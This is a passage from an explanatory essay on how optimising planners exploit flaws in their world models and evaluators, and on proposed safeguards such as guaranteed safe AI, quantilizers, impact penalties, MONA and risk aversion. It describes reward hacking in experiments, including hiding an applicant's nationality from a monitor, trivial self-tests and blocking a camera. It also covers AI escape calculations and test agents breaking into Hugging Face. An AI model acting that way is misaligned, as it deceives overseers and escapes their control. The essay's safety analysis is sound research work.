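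*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a survey of research agendas, linked to this comment as a critique, and a reader objected that it was only a summary. Soares did say that he was restating the idea without defending it. The remark still describes the problem well, and the problem can arise without a hostile program. Suppose the world model contains a mistake that makes a hard task look easy, such as treating a chemical reaction as if it needed no energy. Many of the shortest proofs that the task can succeed may then depend on the mistake, and a program that looks for proofs will find them first.

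### Doubts about the world model

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one or more of the 2024 paper's co-authors, names two critiques as the most substantive. One is *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had also given feedback on the 2024 paper. The other is an essay by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, from which the post takes its quotations on world models.

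Dickson argues that any guarantee will be about a simplified, uncertain picture of the world, not the world itself, and that a proof about physical events would need detailed data on their starting conditions. His example is the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had guaranteed that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had proved anything about the landing, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software.

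These doubts would apply even to a plan drawn at random, and selection makes them more serious. In response to the point about starting conditions, the post argues that a model needs them in full only if its predictions have to be exact. To show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, for example, the model doesn't have to predict the exact temperature.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a bolder reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if an AI is that capable, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument shows at most that something can predict whether a plan will achieve its aim. The AI's knowledge may be in a form that no verifier can use, and it need not include the plan's side effects. The delivery planner, for example, can predict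 parcel deliveries perfectly without any information about ambulances.

They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Outsiders can then read and challenge the assumptions that someone has written down. But the assumption that trucks never slow other traffic isn't written in the depot's model. It follows from the lack of a term for congestion, which a reader has to notice.

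### Replies that weaken the incentive

Some of the replies would give the planner less reason to gather resources or go to extremes. In the 2024 paper, a safety specification must have a maximum, and a footnote says it should be possible to satisfy the specification completely "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". If the depot's specification rewarded ever faster ambulances, a planner would have reason to clear all other traffic from the road. If it only requires that no plan delays an ambulance, a planner gains nothing by doing more.

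A maximum is not enough for this, as the delivery planner's capped score showed, and the footnote gives it only as a necessary condition. The specification also needs a threshold that some plan can meet. Even then, the relief applies only to the specification, not to the planner's objective. The delivery planner would have fully satisfied its specification with either no trucks or 20, and its objective made it send 20.

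The co-authors' post suggests stating the task as a requirement too, which makes it what engineers call a reach-avoid problem. The system has to reach a goal while staying out of unsafe states, and no score ranks the plans that succeed. At the depot, the requirements could be a 90% chance of a delivery and no delay to ambulances. All 17 fleets from 4 to 20 trucks meet both requirements in the model, but 16 of them congest the road. A planner that chose one of these fleets at random would cause congestion 94% of the time, even with no incentive to do so. Removing the score therefore helps only if something else favours small or familiar plans.

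Time limits are the other main reply of this kind. One of davidad's four hypotheses is that developers can limit the period over which a system optimises so that it avoids lock-in, and he wrote that he was "pretty confident" of it. A time limit can remove an incentive. For example, solar panels that take a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them are useless to a planner whose objective ends in six months. But davidad suggested a limit of "some number of decades" for the policy at the top of his system, which is long enough for most investments to produce a net gain. Only the policies that carry out individual tasks have short limits, and the top-level policy chooses their rewards. If the top-level plan requires more land or energy, acquiring it can be one of the short tasks.

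A planner whose objective ends at a certain date also has no reason to leave things in good order afterwards. The specification has to cover the period after that date, and it can do so only as far ahead as the world model predicts reliably.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that operators could approve a system for a short period, after which it would stop or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier had approved it again. Verification is easier over a short period. In the footnote's formula, 10 steps with ε = 0.001 give 99%. Ten such periods in a row still give about 90%, the same as 100 steps at once, so shorter periods alone don't reduce the total risk. They do reduce it if people learn between periods, for instance, that the road was slower than the model predicted, and correct the model before approving the next period.

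The paper mentions one requirement that targets the incentive directly, namely that the AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. This might suit a system that only answers questions, but it doesn't suit a planner whose objective is to deliver medical parcels to a town.

### Replies that shrink the errors or catch them

Most of the proposal's technical work concerns errors and does not change the planner's incentives. The central idea is a world model that overestimates the range of possible outcomes. For each state and action, the model returns a set of probability distributions, and a plan passes only if it is acceptable under every distribution in the set.

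The depot example shows how this differs from averaging. Suppose the engineers have two models of the road. In one, trucks never slow other traffic. In the other, which they consider 1% likely, each truck beyond the fourth delays an ambulance by a minute. With 20 trucks, the second model predicts a delay of 16 minutes, but the average weighted by probability is only about 10 seconds. A specification that limits the average delay to 30 seconds allows the plan. A verifier that requires the limit to hold in both models rejects every fleet of five or more trucks.

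With this kind of guarantee, if the set contains the truth for every state and action that an approved plan can reach, then every approved plan is safe, even if the planner found it by searching hard for a high score. This solves the problem with ε, but the condition is demanding, because the planner may find its best-scoring plan in the one situation where the set leaves out the truth. If neither of the depot's models included congestion, the verifier would again approve 20 trucks.

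The engineers can guard against causes they haven't thought of. Since the specification covers ambulance delays, the model needs a term for them, and the engineers could let that term take any value for fleets larger than they have tested. No plan with more than four trucks would then pass, even though nobody had considered congestion. But this confines the planner to the tested range, just as a fixed limit of four trucks would. To allow more trucks, someone has to narrow the set of possible values by claiming, for example, that six trucks can't delay anyone. Each such claim may be wrong, and the planner will use the ones that raise its score.

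A useful set also cannot be too wide. Soares observed that a literal worst case would include extremely unlikely movements of heat, which no policy could withstand. The sets therefore contain probability distributions rather than single outcomes, so that each distribution can still treat such events as negligible. The sets must be wide enough to expose every harmful plan but narrow enough to allow a useful one. Soares wrote that much of the work in davidad's plan lies in choosing such sets, and that if this can be done, a toy example should show it. He reported that davidad agreed and had such a demonstration on his list.

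The co-authors' post gives a biological example of how a cautious model can avoid simulating everything. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, scientists could check every pairing of a protein the virus codes for with a protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any would let the virus in, without modeling the rest of the body. The test would err on the safe side by also rejecting some useful gene therapies. But it covers only infection. A planner looking for a genetic sequence with some other effect could still propose one that codes for a poison, unless the specification covered poisons too. Minimum levels for omitted attributes had the same limitation, since each protected only the attribute it was set for.

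People can also look for gaps before the planner does. In davidad's design, some AI services would generate sequences of events that the formal model allows but people would find very surprising. Others would generate events that satisfy everyone's stated wishes but that people would strongly disapprove of. This could well have exposed the gap at the depot, because anyone who reads that 20 trucks fill the only road and an ambulance passes at normal speed will see that something is missing. It works less well in fields such as new chemistry, where people don't know what should surprise them.

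#### Monitoring with a fallback

Even a careful model may prove wrong after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest watching for signs that the world doesn't match the model and disabling the system when they appear. Disabling it can itself be dangerous, as with the controller of a moving car, so the system also needs a simpler backup that can bring it to a safe state.

The co-authors' post describes one version, the black-box simplex architecture, which has an advanced controller and a cautious baseline controller. The verifier checks, a couple of steps ahead, that the baseline controller could still recover, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced controller will always be safe. If two more steps would take the system past the point where the baseline controller could recover, the baseline controller takes over at the next step.

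Monitoring can help even when selection has favored plans that run into errors. The earlier plan with 20 unfamiliar steps had a 12% chance of avoiding errors throughout. If a monitor caught nine out of ten errors before they did harm, the chance of an uncaught error would fall from 10% to 1% per unfamiliar step, and the plan's chance of finishing safely would rise to 82%. A planner that works only from its world model wouldn't try to evade the monitor, since the model never predicts its own errors. Pressure to evade the monitor could arise if developers kept retraining the planner on whichever plans the monitor had let through.

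The fallback works only if the monitor measures the right quantity in time. At the depot, the dispatchers could learn about the effect on ambulances by timing the trucks, but not by counting the parcels that arrive. If the trucks left one at a time, the dispatchers would notice the fifth one slowing down and could stop there. If all 20 left together, the road would be blocked before the first measurement, and it would be too late to send only four. Predicting which states the baseline controller can recover from also requires a model. For self-driving cars, the 2024 paper proposes that the backup's model make weaker assumptions about the surroundings, so that it is less likely to fail at the same time as the main one.

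#### Narrow domains

According to the co-authors' post, the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that aren't dominated by chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids, supply chains and research processes. It doesn't suit chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people do. The post also doesn't claim to cover an AI that can discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This puts one of Bostrom's worries, that a system might use phenomena nobody knows about, out of scope.

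Restricting a planner to a narrow domain can both reduce errors and weaken incentives. Engineers have already tested the equations for how current flows through a grid, and a planner that can only charge and discharge batteries can't buy land. It may still have an incentive to control as many batteries as possible, and some of its plans may be unfamiliar even though the physics is well understood. SAGEflex, a British project, is about coordinating millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) explains that a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting the learning method involved. Operators have much less experience with millions of devices changing their behaviour at the same moment than with power lines.

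Dickson doubts that narrow uses will help much with the largest risks. He argues that if people can't prove a DNA synthesiser is safe, they can hardly expect proofs against an AI that has escaped control. The post answers that many narrow applications together could secure power grids, water supplies and software, giving a hostile person or AI fewer ways to cause harm. That is a reasonable case for funding the work, but it doesn't show that the guarantees are reliable for planners in wider domains.

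### Limiting how much the planner can choose

Another reply in the post is to limit the AI's choice of plan. This was originally meant to stop a clever AI from hiding messages or harmful effects in a plan that passes verification. The verifier would prove that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, a choice that carries at most one bit of information. Where this is too strict, designers could limit the choice to a few bits.

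A limit of this kind gives a bound on how far selection can raise the risk. A choice of *k* bits is a choice among 2^*k* candidates. Suppose someone draws the candidates without regard to the errors, and each has a flaw with probability *p*. The planner can propose a flawed plan only if at least one candidate has a flaw, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the individual chances:

chance of a flawed proposal ≤ 2^*k* × *p*

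With 10 bits there are 1,024 candidates. If one plan in a million has a flaw, the bound is 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. The bound holds for any planner objective, even if the planner can locate the flaws and selects for them. It also holds if the flaws are related to one another. Each additional bit doubles the bound, so at 20 bits it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

The candidates must be drawn without regard to the errors. If a program searches a billion plans, of which one in a million, or 1,000, have a flaw that inflates the score, and passes on the 1,024 with the highest scores, all 1,000 flawed plans may be among them, making up about 98% of the candidates. The final choice still uses only 10 bits of selection, but narrowing a billion plans to 1,024 already used about 20 bits, which the limit doesn't include. The candidates and the figure for *p* therefore both have to come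 from something like the base distribution. Confirming a rate of one in a million by testing alone would take about 3 million trials without a failure. Quantilizers, which choose at random among the better plans of a base distribution, rely on a similar calculation.

The limit also has to apply to the number of candidates. The post's wording suggests a limit on the entropy of the choice, which measures its average information. A planner could give a standard answer 99% of the time and choose among a million candidates the other 1%. The entropy is then less than a third of a bit, so with *p* at one in a million, 2^*k* × *p* would put the risk at about one in a million. But a million independently drawn candidates have a 63% chance of including at least one flawed plan, so the real risk can be as high as 0.6%.

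Proof that a solution is unique avoids these difficulties only if the problem itself doesn't select for a high score. "The plan with the most deliveries" usually has a single answer, and at the depot it is 20 trucks. A verifier could prove that this answer is correct and unique, which would leave the planner no room to hide anything in it, but the question people asked would still select for a high score. Uniqueness therefore protects against what a planner might slip into its answers, but not against an objective that leads to the flaw.

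### Where ARIA's programme stands

The main public test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed and initially ran the programme, and its thesis largely replaced his Open Agency Architecture draft. According to the University of Oxford, it had £59 million in funding in April 2025, and nine research teams were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI in areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. That June, ARIA invited bids for a single team to lead the machine-learning part, with a budget of £18 million according to DevelopmentAid's grant listing, *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025).

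ARIA changed the plan in November 2025. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, it announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems that use the programme's tools and would instead expand the tools themselves, because general AI systems had advanced faster than expected. It said its belief in the programme's vision was unchanged.

ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page describes a broader set of mathematical tools for assurance, to be demonstrated in cybersecurity. Dalrymple has become technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, has taken over as programme director. In the revised version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann recalls that the original thesis was meant to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business and in safety-critical fields. ARIA opened its latest funding round on 4 September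 2026, with proposals due by 31 October and decisions on 30 November. It expects to fund a small number of projects and may fund none.

Dalrymple has since sounded less hopeful about guarantees for the most capable systems. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported that he told the *Guardian*, while still programme director, that the science needed to make such systems reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He called controlling and mitigating the downsides the next best thing.

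Cybersecurity is a favourable field for a first demonstration, because people wrote the software and can describe exactly what each instruction should do. Developers have already used formal methods there, for example to fully verify seL4, the core of an operating system. But software runs on physical machines, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The attackers searched for a way in, much as a planner searches for a high score, and found one in something the proofs didn't cover.

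## Planners designed not to maximise

Guaranteed safe AI lets the planner search for the highest-scoring plan and tries to block any bad plans it finds. Other researchers propose changing the planner so that it stops short of the highest-scoring plan or gives extreme plans low scores.

### Drawing from the best plans people already use

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a planner called a *quantilizer*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it starts from a distribution of plans, such as those people might carry out, weighted by how likely people are to choose them. It ranks these plans by predicted score and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*, which is the best 1% when *q* = 0.01.

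The guarantee takes a few lines to derive. Let *B*(*F*) be the probability that a plan drawn from the base distribution belongs to some set *F*, such as the plans that contain a flaw. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction *q* and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1 again, which means dividing them by *q*. A plan that survives is therefore 1/*q* times as likely as before, and a plan that doesn't has a probability of zero. For any set *F*,

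chance that the quantilizer chooses a plan in *F* ≤ *B*(*F*) / *q*

If one plan in 10,000 has a flaw and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer chooses a flawed plan at most one time in 100. It reaches this limit only if every flawed plan is among the top 1%, which is roughly what the argument about selection implies. A maximiser might choose a flawed plan every time. The same reasoning limits expected harm to at most 10 times that of the base distribution for *q* = 0.1 and 100 times for *q* = 0.01.

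Nobody has to know where the flaws are, or whether they lie in the world model, the specification or the verifier. Taylor also showed that no other planner with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. If no plan may become more than 1/*q* times as likely, a planner does best by raising the highest-scoring plans to that limit, working downwards until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what the quantilizer does.

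To see what *q* does in practice, suppose the depot's dispatchers send two trucks on most days, four on 10% of days, and all 20 on one day in 10,000, instead of never sending more than four. The objective is the number of deliveries.

| *q* | Chance of sending 20 trucks | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the dispatchers) | 0.01% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 2.01 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2.08 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 2.80 |
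| 0.0001 | 100% | 10.00 |

The planner achieves most of the safe improvement at *q* = 0.1, where it nearly always sends four trucks. Lowering *q* further raises expected deliveries only because the planner blocks the road more often. An operator who saw only the expected deliveries would be tempted to keep lowering *q*.

A quantilizer can use a verifier by drawing only from the plans that pass. If half of the base distribution passes, each of those plans is twice as likely before the draw, so the bound becomes 2*B*(*F*)/*q*, where *F* now contains only the flawed plans that pass.

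### What the guarantee depends on

The bound is useful only if harmful plans are rare enough in the base distribution. If one human plan in 100 does serious harm, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. A useful distribution may also be hard to get. A very accurate model of a careful dispatcher might predict four trucks with near certainty, leaving the planner no real choice. A less accurate model would give more variety, but some of it would come from the model's mistakes.

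The risk also grows with repeated use. A planner with a 1% chance of blocking the road each day has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 days, compared with about 1% for the dispatchers. The problem is much worse if the planner draws each step of a plan separately, because each step can then become 1/*q* times as likely, and a sequence of *n* steps (1/*q*)^*n* times as likely. With *q* = 0.1 and ten steps, that is a factor of ten billion. Sending one more truck is ordinary, but a planner that does so 20 times sends a convoy that no dispatcher would have considered. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary plans tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

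Drawing a whole plan at once avoids the multiplication, but then the base distribution has to consist of whole plans. This is a problem for the ambitious projects Barnett and Gillen have in mind. If one human attempt in a million at curing some disease would succeed, the quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a million to succeed most of the time. That allows a flaw to become about a million times as likely as it is among human attempts.

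Building one is a further problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Why "good enough" isn't the same as moderate

*Satisficing* is an older idea in which the planner accepts any plan whose score reaches a threshold. MIRI presents the quantilizer as a formal version of satisficing. A threshold alone gives much less protection than a quantilizer, because nearly all the fleets that met the depot's 90% threshold also blocked the road.

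Satisficing doesn't remove the tendency to choose paths with more options either. In the two-path example, with rewards of 1, 2 and 3, suppose a planner accepts any reward of at least 2 and picks at random between the two outcomes that qualify. In a third of the orderings, the single outcome on the left has the lowest reward, and the planner always goes right. In the rest, it goes right half the time. Over all six orderings it goes right two-thirds of the time, as often as a maximiser.

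The planner's choice depends on the order in which it considers plans. Suppose it draws plans from the dispatchers' habits and stops at the first acceptable one. Even a modest-sounding threshold is then safe only if ordinary plans often reach it. With a 90% threshold, 10.01% of the dispatchers' days qualify, so the planner sends 20 trucks about one time in 1,000, almost the same as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. If someone raises the threshold to 95%, sending four trucks no longer qualifies, and the planner sends 20 every day because that is the only acceptable plan in the distribution.

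MIRI also reports the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since a maximiser is very good at reaching thresholds. A quantilizer can avoid this if handing a decision to a maximiser is very unlikely under its base distribution. That depends on people rarely doing it, and it would be routine in a distribution based on the decisions of a company that already uses maximising planners.

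### Penalising changes in what the planner could do

Impact penalties leave the planner maximising but subtract something from the score of plans that change the world a lot. The hard part is measuring "a lot" without a list of everything that matters. Turner and colleagues proposed a measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). They compare how well the planner could pursue a set of other objectives after an action with how well it could pursue them after doing nothing. The adjusted reward is

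*R*\_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)| / Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)

- *R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for action *a* in state *s*, which the designers may have specified wrongly.
- *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the highest total reward the planner could collect under auxiliary objective *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that objective as well as possible.
- *a*₀ is the baseline action, usually doing nothing.
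- λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the sum at the bottom makes the penalty a relative change, and this works if the auxiliary rewards are positive.

In the depot example, the main objective is the chance of at least one delivery, and the single auxiliary objective is the number of parcels that the remaining trucks could deliver to a second town that afternoon. If the planner does nothing, all 20 trucks remain and can make 10 deliveries on average. If it sends *r* trucks, the rest can make 10 − 0.5*r* on average. The relative change is 0.05*r*, so with λ = 1 the penalty is 0.05 per truck, the same as the fixed penalty that stopped the planner at four trucks earlier. With λ = 0.6 the penalty is 0.03 per truck, so the planner sends five trucks and the ambulance is late.

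The absolute value in the formula matters for the instrumental incentive because it counts gains in ability as well as losses. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), this also helps avoid giving the planner a reason to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. The original motive was to keep later correction possible. Turner and colleagues treat writing an objective as a repeated game, in which designers see what the planner does and revise the objective. A revision is useless if the planner has already made the right outcome impossible. Keeping many objectives within reach often keeps the right one within reach, even if nobody has written it down.

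*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's thesis, reports encouraging results from small tests in a range of gridworlds, simple environments in which a program moves around a board of squares. Randomly generated auxiliary objectives were enough to make the planner careful and effective, although they carried no information about what the designers wanted. The method also compared favourably with one that preserves the planner's ability to reach other states.

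Choosing λ is difficult because, as at the depot, a small change can be enough to make the planner start causing harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed λ with one that changes as the system runs, and derives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone still has to notice those outcomes, so the method would help with late ambulances only if staff at the depot heard about them.

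The formula has other weaknesses. The planner computes each *Q*ᵢ in its world model, so if the model leaves out congestion, no *Q*ᵢ will reflect a blocked road. The formula also measures only what the planner could do. If the planner set up a separate system that gathered resources but that it couldn't direct, its own abilities might hardly change. And doing nothing is a poor baseline where inaction causes harm, as it would for a program steering a car.

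A less obvious weakness comes from assuming that the planner acts as well as possible from the next step on. Suppose the auxiliary objective is the depot's total deliveries over all future days, with a discount factor of 0.99. Twenty trucks give a total of 1,000, and 30 trucks give 1,500. If today is the only chance to buy ten more, buying them changes the total by 50%. If the depot could buy them on any day, waiting loses only one day of extra deliveries, so doing nothing today still gives a total of 1,495. Buying now then changes the total by 0.3%, and the penalty almost disappears. The formula therefore does least to discourage acquiring resources that anyone can buy at any time, such as rented servers.

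### Training on approval instead of outcomes

Designers can also make a planner short-sighted, which keeps it from setting up long schemes but makes it less useful, since useful work takes many steps. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to get long plans from short-sighted training in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval").

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to raise the sum of all later rewards. MONA adjusts it to raise only

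*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The overseer judges the action without seeing what comes of it. An action that pays off later for reasons the overseer can't see therefore earns nothing extra. Farquhar and colleagues proved, in a formal diagram of causes and rewards, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control future states or future rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

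They tested this on *multi-step reward hacking*, their term for an undesired strategy that scores well and takes at least two coordinated steps. In all their experiments, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in how far ahead they optimised.

In the coding task, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and its programs did badly on good tests it hadn't seen. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on the unseen tests.

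In the loan task, the ordinary model learned a behaviour that was harder to detect. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that cash flow indicated the "correct" answer 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. The ordinary model learned to score higher than is possible without knowing nationality, while monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

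The third environment was a gridworld with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and the camera ends the game once it detects a box going in. An agent that looks far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes both boxes in. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped, as intended. Adding noise to the approval meant the agent had to look further ahead to do the task, but the researchers still found a horizon at which it performed well without blocking the camera.

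These demonstrations use environments designed to tempt the agent, and the two with language models last only two steps. The researchers also prompted the coding model to act as a "bad programmer", so that training could improve it. In a fourth environment, a series of auctions, they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at low prices, but the agents ended up bidding to their limits with either ordinary training or MONA, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

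MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes a single step. The coding model could still write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Checked planning has the same problem when the planner proposes a complete plan, such as "send 20 trucks", in one large step, because no earlier step sets up a later one. For MONA to help, the designers would have to divide the plan into pieces small enough for an overseer to judge.

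In one version of the loan task, the approval came from letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job and scoring its decision. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary again, and the frozen copy picked it up. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its consequences. They think that simulating the rest of the plan and scoring the result gives up most of the benefit. A planner that predicts results with a world model does something close to this.

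The approval also doesn't remove the instrumental incentive. An overseer who understands that more servers will help later will approve of renting them, so the agent will learn to rent them. MONA can remove the reward for gaining resources in ways, or for purposes, that the overseer doesn't understand. It therefore acts mainly on the second premise of the argument about selection, by keeping plans within what people can foresee, and its protection is limited by their foresight.

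### AI systems that avoid gambles

A different proposal accepts that an AI system might want resources and tries to make it unwilling to take risks to get them. Salamon's talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, starts with an AI that is confined to a box and estimates that an escape attempt would have an 80% chance of success. Whether the AI should try depends on how much it values what it could get outside compared with what it has now.

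For example, an AI system might value *x* units of resources at *x*/(*x* + 0.1), which rises quickly at first and never reaches 1. The system has 1 unit, worth 0.91. A successful escape would give it a billion units, worth almost 1, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. An 80% chance of escaping is worth 0.80, so the system stays. A system that valued each unit equally would try to escape even with a one-in-a-million chance of success, because it would get 1,000 units on average.

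At a 95% chance of success, however, the escape is worth 0.95 and the cautious system tries too. Its makers can prevent this by paying it more for cooperating. Ten units are enough to outweigh a 99% chance of success and 100 units a 99.9% chance, so each tenfold cut in the chance of failure requires about ten times the payment. Forethought, a research organisation that has published a more recent version of the proposal, accepts that the proposal won't work for systems powerful enough to rebel with near-certain success, but expects it to work for earlier systems, whose rebellion has a real chance of failing.

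One reader objected that this removes warnings, because if cautious systems don't attempt rebellions that might fail, people may see no attempt until one succeeds. Forethought replied that a system could reveal compelling evidence of its own or other systems' bad intentions in exchange for payment, which would give a similar warning without the damage. That works only if the system trusts people to pay and people believe the evidence.

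A system could also reason its way out of its caution, but decision theory gives it no particular reason to, since an agent can maximise expected value and still value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Forethought contrasts its proposal with quantilizers on this point, and says that how to train a quantilizer remains an open problem. But such an agent is still a maximiser, so if its world model wrongly gives some route a 99.9% chance of success, it will find that route attractive for the same reason any other planner would.

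Another reader suggested that a system also needs diminishing returns to keep it from finishing its task and then using up the world's resources to make sure it had measured correctly. That may be true, but the delivery planner example showed that diminishing returns aren't enough if nothing counts against using more resources. Risk aversion discourages gambles, but sending spare trucks or renting affordable servers isn't a gamble. A cautious planner may even use more of both as insurance.

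### Do capable agents look for flaws in their own evaluators?

All these methods assume that a planner would, by default, search for the highest score and so find the errors. Some researchers dispute this, including Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who developed *shard theory*, an account of how trained systems come to value things. On their view, a well-designed agent doesn't try to get the highest possible rating from its evaluator, the part that rates plans. Alignment researchers debated this online using the example of an agent that has learned to value diamonds but whose evaluator mistakes an imitation for a real one.

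According to the selection argument, the agent will make imitations, because it can make far more of them and they get a much higher total score.

The opposing side answered that the agent is looking for diamonds, not a high score, and uses its planning ability to answer questions like "how do people mine diamonds?". Imitations come from a different process, which training never rewarded and the agent has no reason to investigate. Similarly, someone choosing a plan doesn't pay a consultant to write the most convincing plan imaginable, because they know that a convincing plan can be wrong.

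Critics replied that this describes a rather unimaginative agent. A person who has only saved lives in ordinary ways can still think of uploading minds to a computer, and may decide that this counts as saving lives. Training corrects the flaws an agent finds during training, but a new environment brings new ones. There is also no reason to expect that the plans the agent fails to consider will be the ones its evaluator overrates.

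Suppose a program that generates realistic pictures of faces draws 10,000 pictures, and we keep the five that a face-recognition program scores highest. A participant on the opposing side bet that all five would be faces, even though some images that look like nothing to a person would score higher. The bet is probably right, and the quantilizer's bound explains why. Picking one of the top five at random makes a trick image at most 2,000 times as likely as in a single draw, and a good generator almost never produces one. But a program that alters the pixels directly to raise the score isn't limited to pictures a generator would be likely to produce, and such programs readily find images that fool recognition systems.

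The dispute is largely about how hard an agent searches and where its candidate plans come from. An agent that considers a handful of plans, all similar to ones that have worked, has something like a quantilizer's protection, even if nobody designed it that way. That protection weakens as the agent considers more plans or invents stranger ones, but those changes also make it more capable. Both sides agreed that an agent that evaluates every possible future and favours the best needs an evaluator without exploitable flaws. The planners that guaranteed safe AI would check are much closer to that agent, because they work by scoring many candidates.

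The experiments with learned simulators also count against part of the optimistic view. The Doom agent never had to look for flaws in its simulator, because the search over variants of the agent found them. A process that exploits an evaluator may therefore produce an agent that has no inclination to exploit it.

### What the planner gives up

How much performance each method gives up depends on the task. A quantilizer loses whatever only rare plans can achieve. With *q* = 0.01, the expected number of deliveries at the depot is 2.08 for a quantilizer and 10 for a maximiser. An impact penalty rules out plans that need large changes, including good ones, and at the depot it limits the chance of a delivery to 93.75%. Risk aversion loses little in routine work, but it gives up gambles with a high average return and requires payments from the planner's makers.

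MONA can keep an agent from learning good moves that its overseer doesn't recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved it. They prove that MONA can still improve on an expert, and that the trained agent does at least as well as the expert if the approval equals the reward that the expert could expect to collect from the next state on. They consider the risks of current systems limited and recommend better monitoring for them instead of MONA.

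A competitor that maximises the predicted score will always do at least as well on that score, but whether it does better in reality depends on where the errors are. In the coding task, the model trained with MONA collected less reward and wrote better programs. A company selling those programs would have a commercial reason to give up the extra reward if it had good tests of its own.

In the depot example, if congestion delays the trucks as well as ambulances, the maximising depot pays for 20 trucks and delivers no more than a depot that sends four. Its customers and accountants would soon notice. If congestion delays only ambulances, the maximising depot delivers nearly five times as many parcels as the one with a quantilizer. A town that pays by the parcel will then hire the maximising depot, unless that depot has to pay for the delays.

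## Language-model agents given narrow tasks

*Language-model agents* work on real computers, whereas the depot planner and the game agents act only inside small worlds built for them. A surrounding program runs a language model in a loop. The model writes out its reasoning, uses a tool such as a command line, reads the result, and continues until it submits an answer or its budget runs out. Such an agent rarely scores a list of finished plans, so it is a planner only in a loose sense, but it does weigh possible steps by what it expects them to achieve. Its tasks are often narrow, such as repairing a program so that it passes a set of tests. The objective is then bounded, because the score can't rise above a pass. If bounded objectives restrain planners, these agents should stay close to their tasks.

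### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each task names a program and a flaw, and an agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions told agents to use only the named flaw and warned that any other method would fail. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

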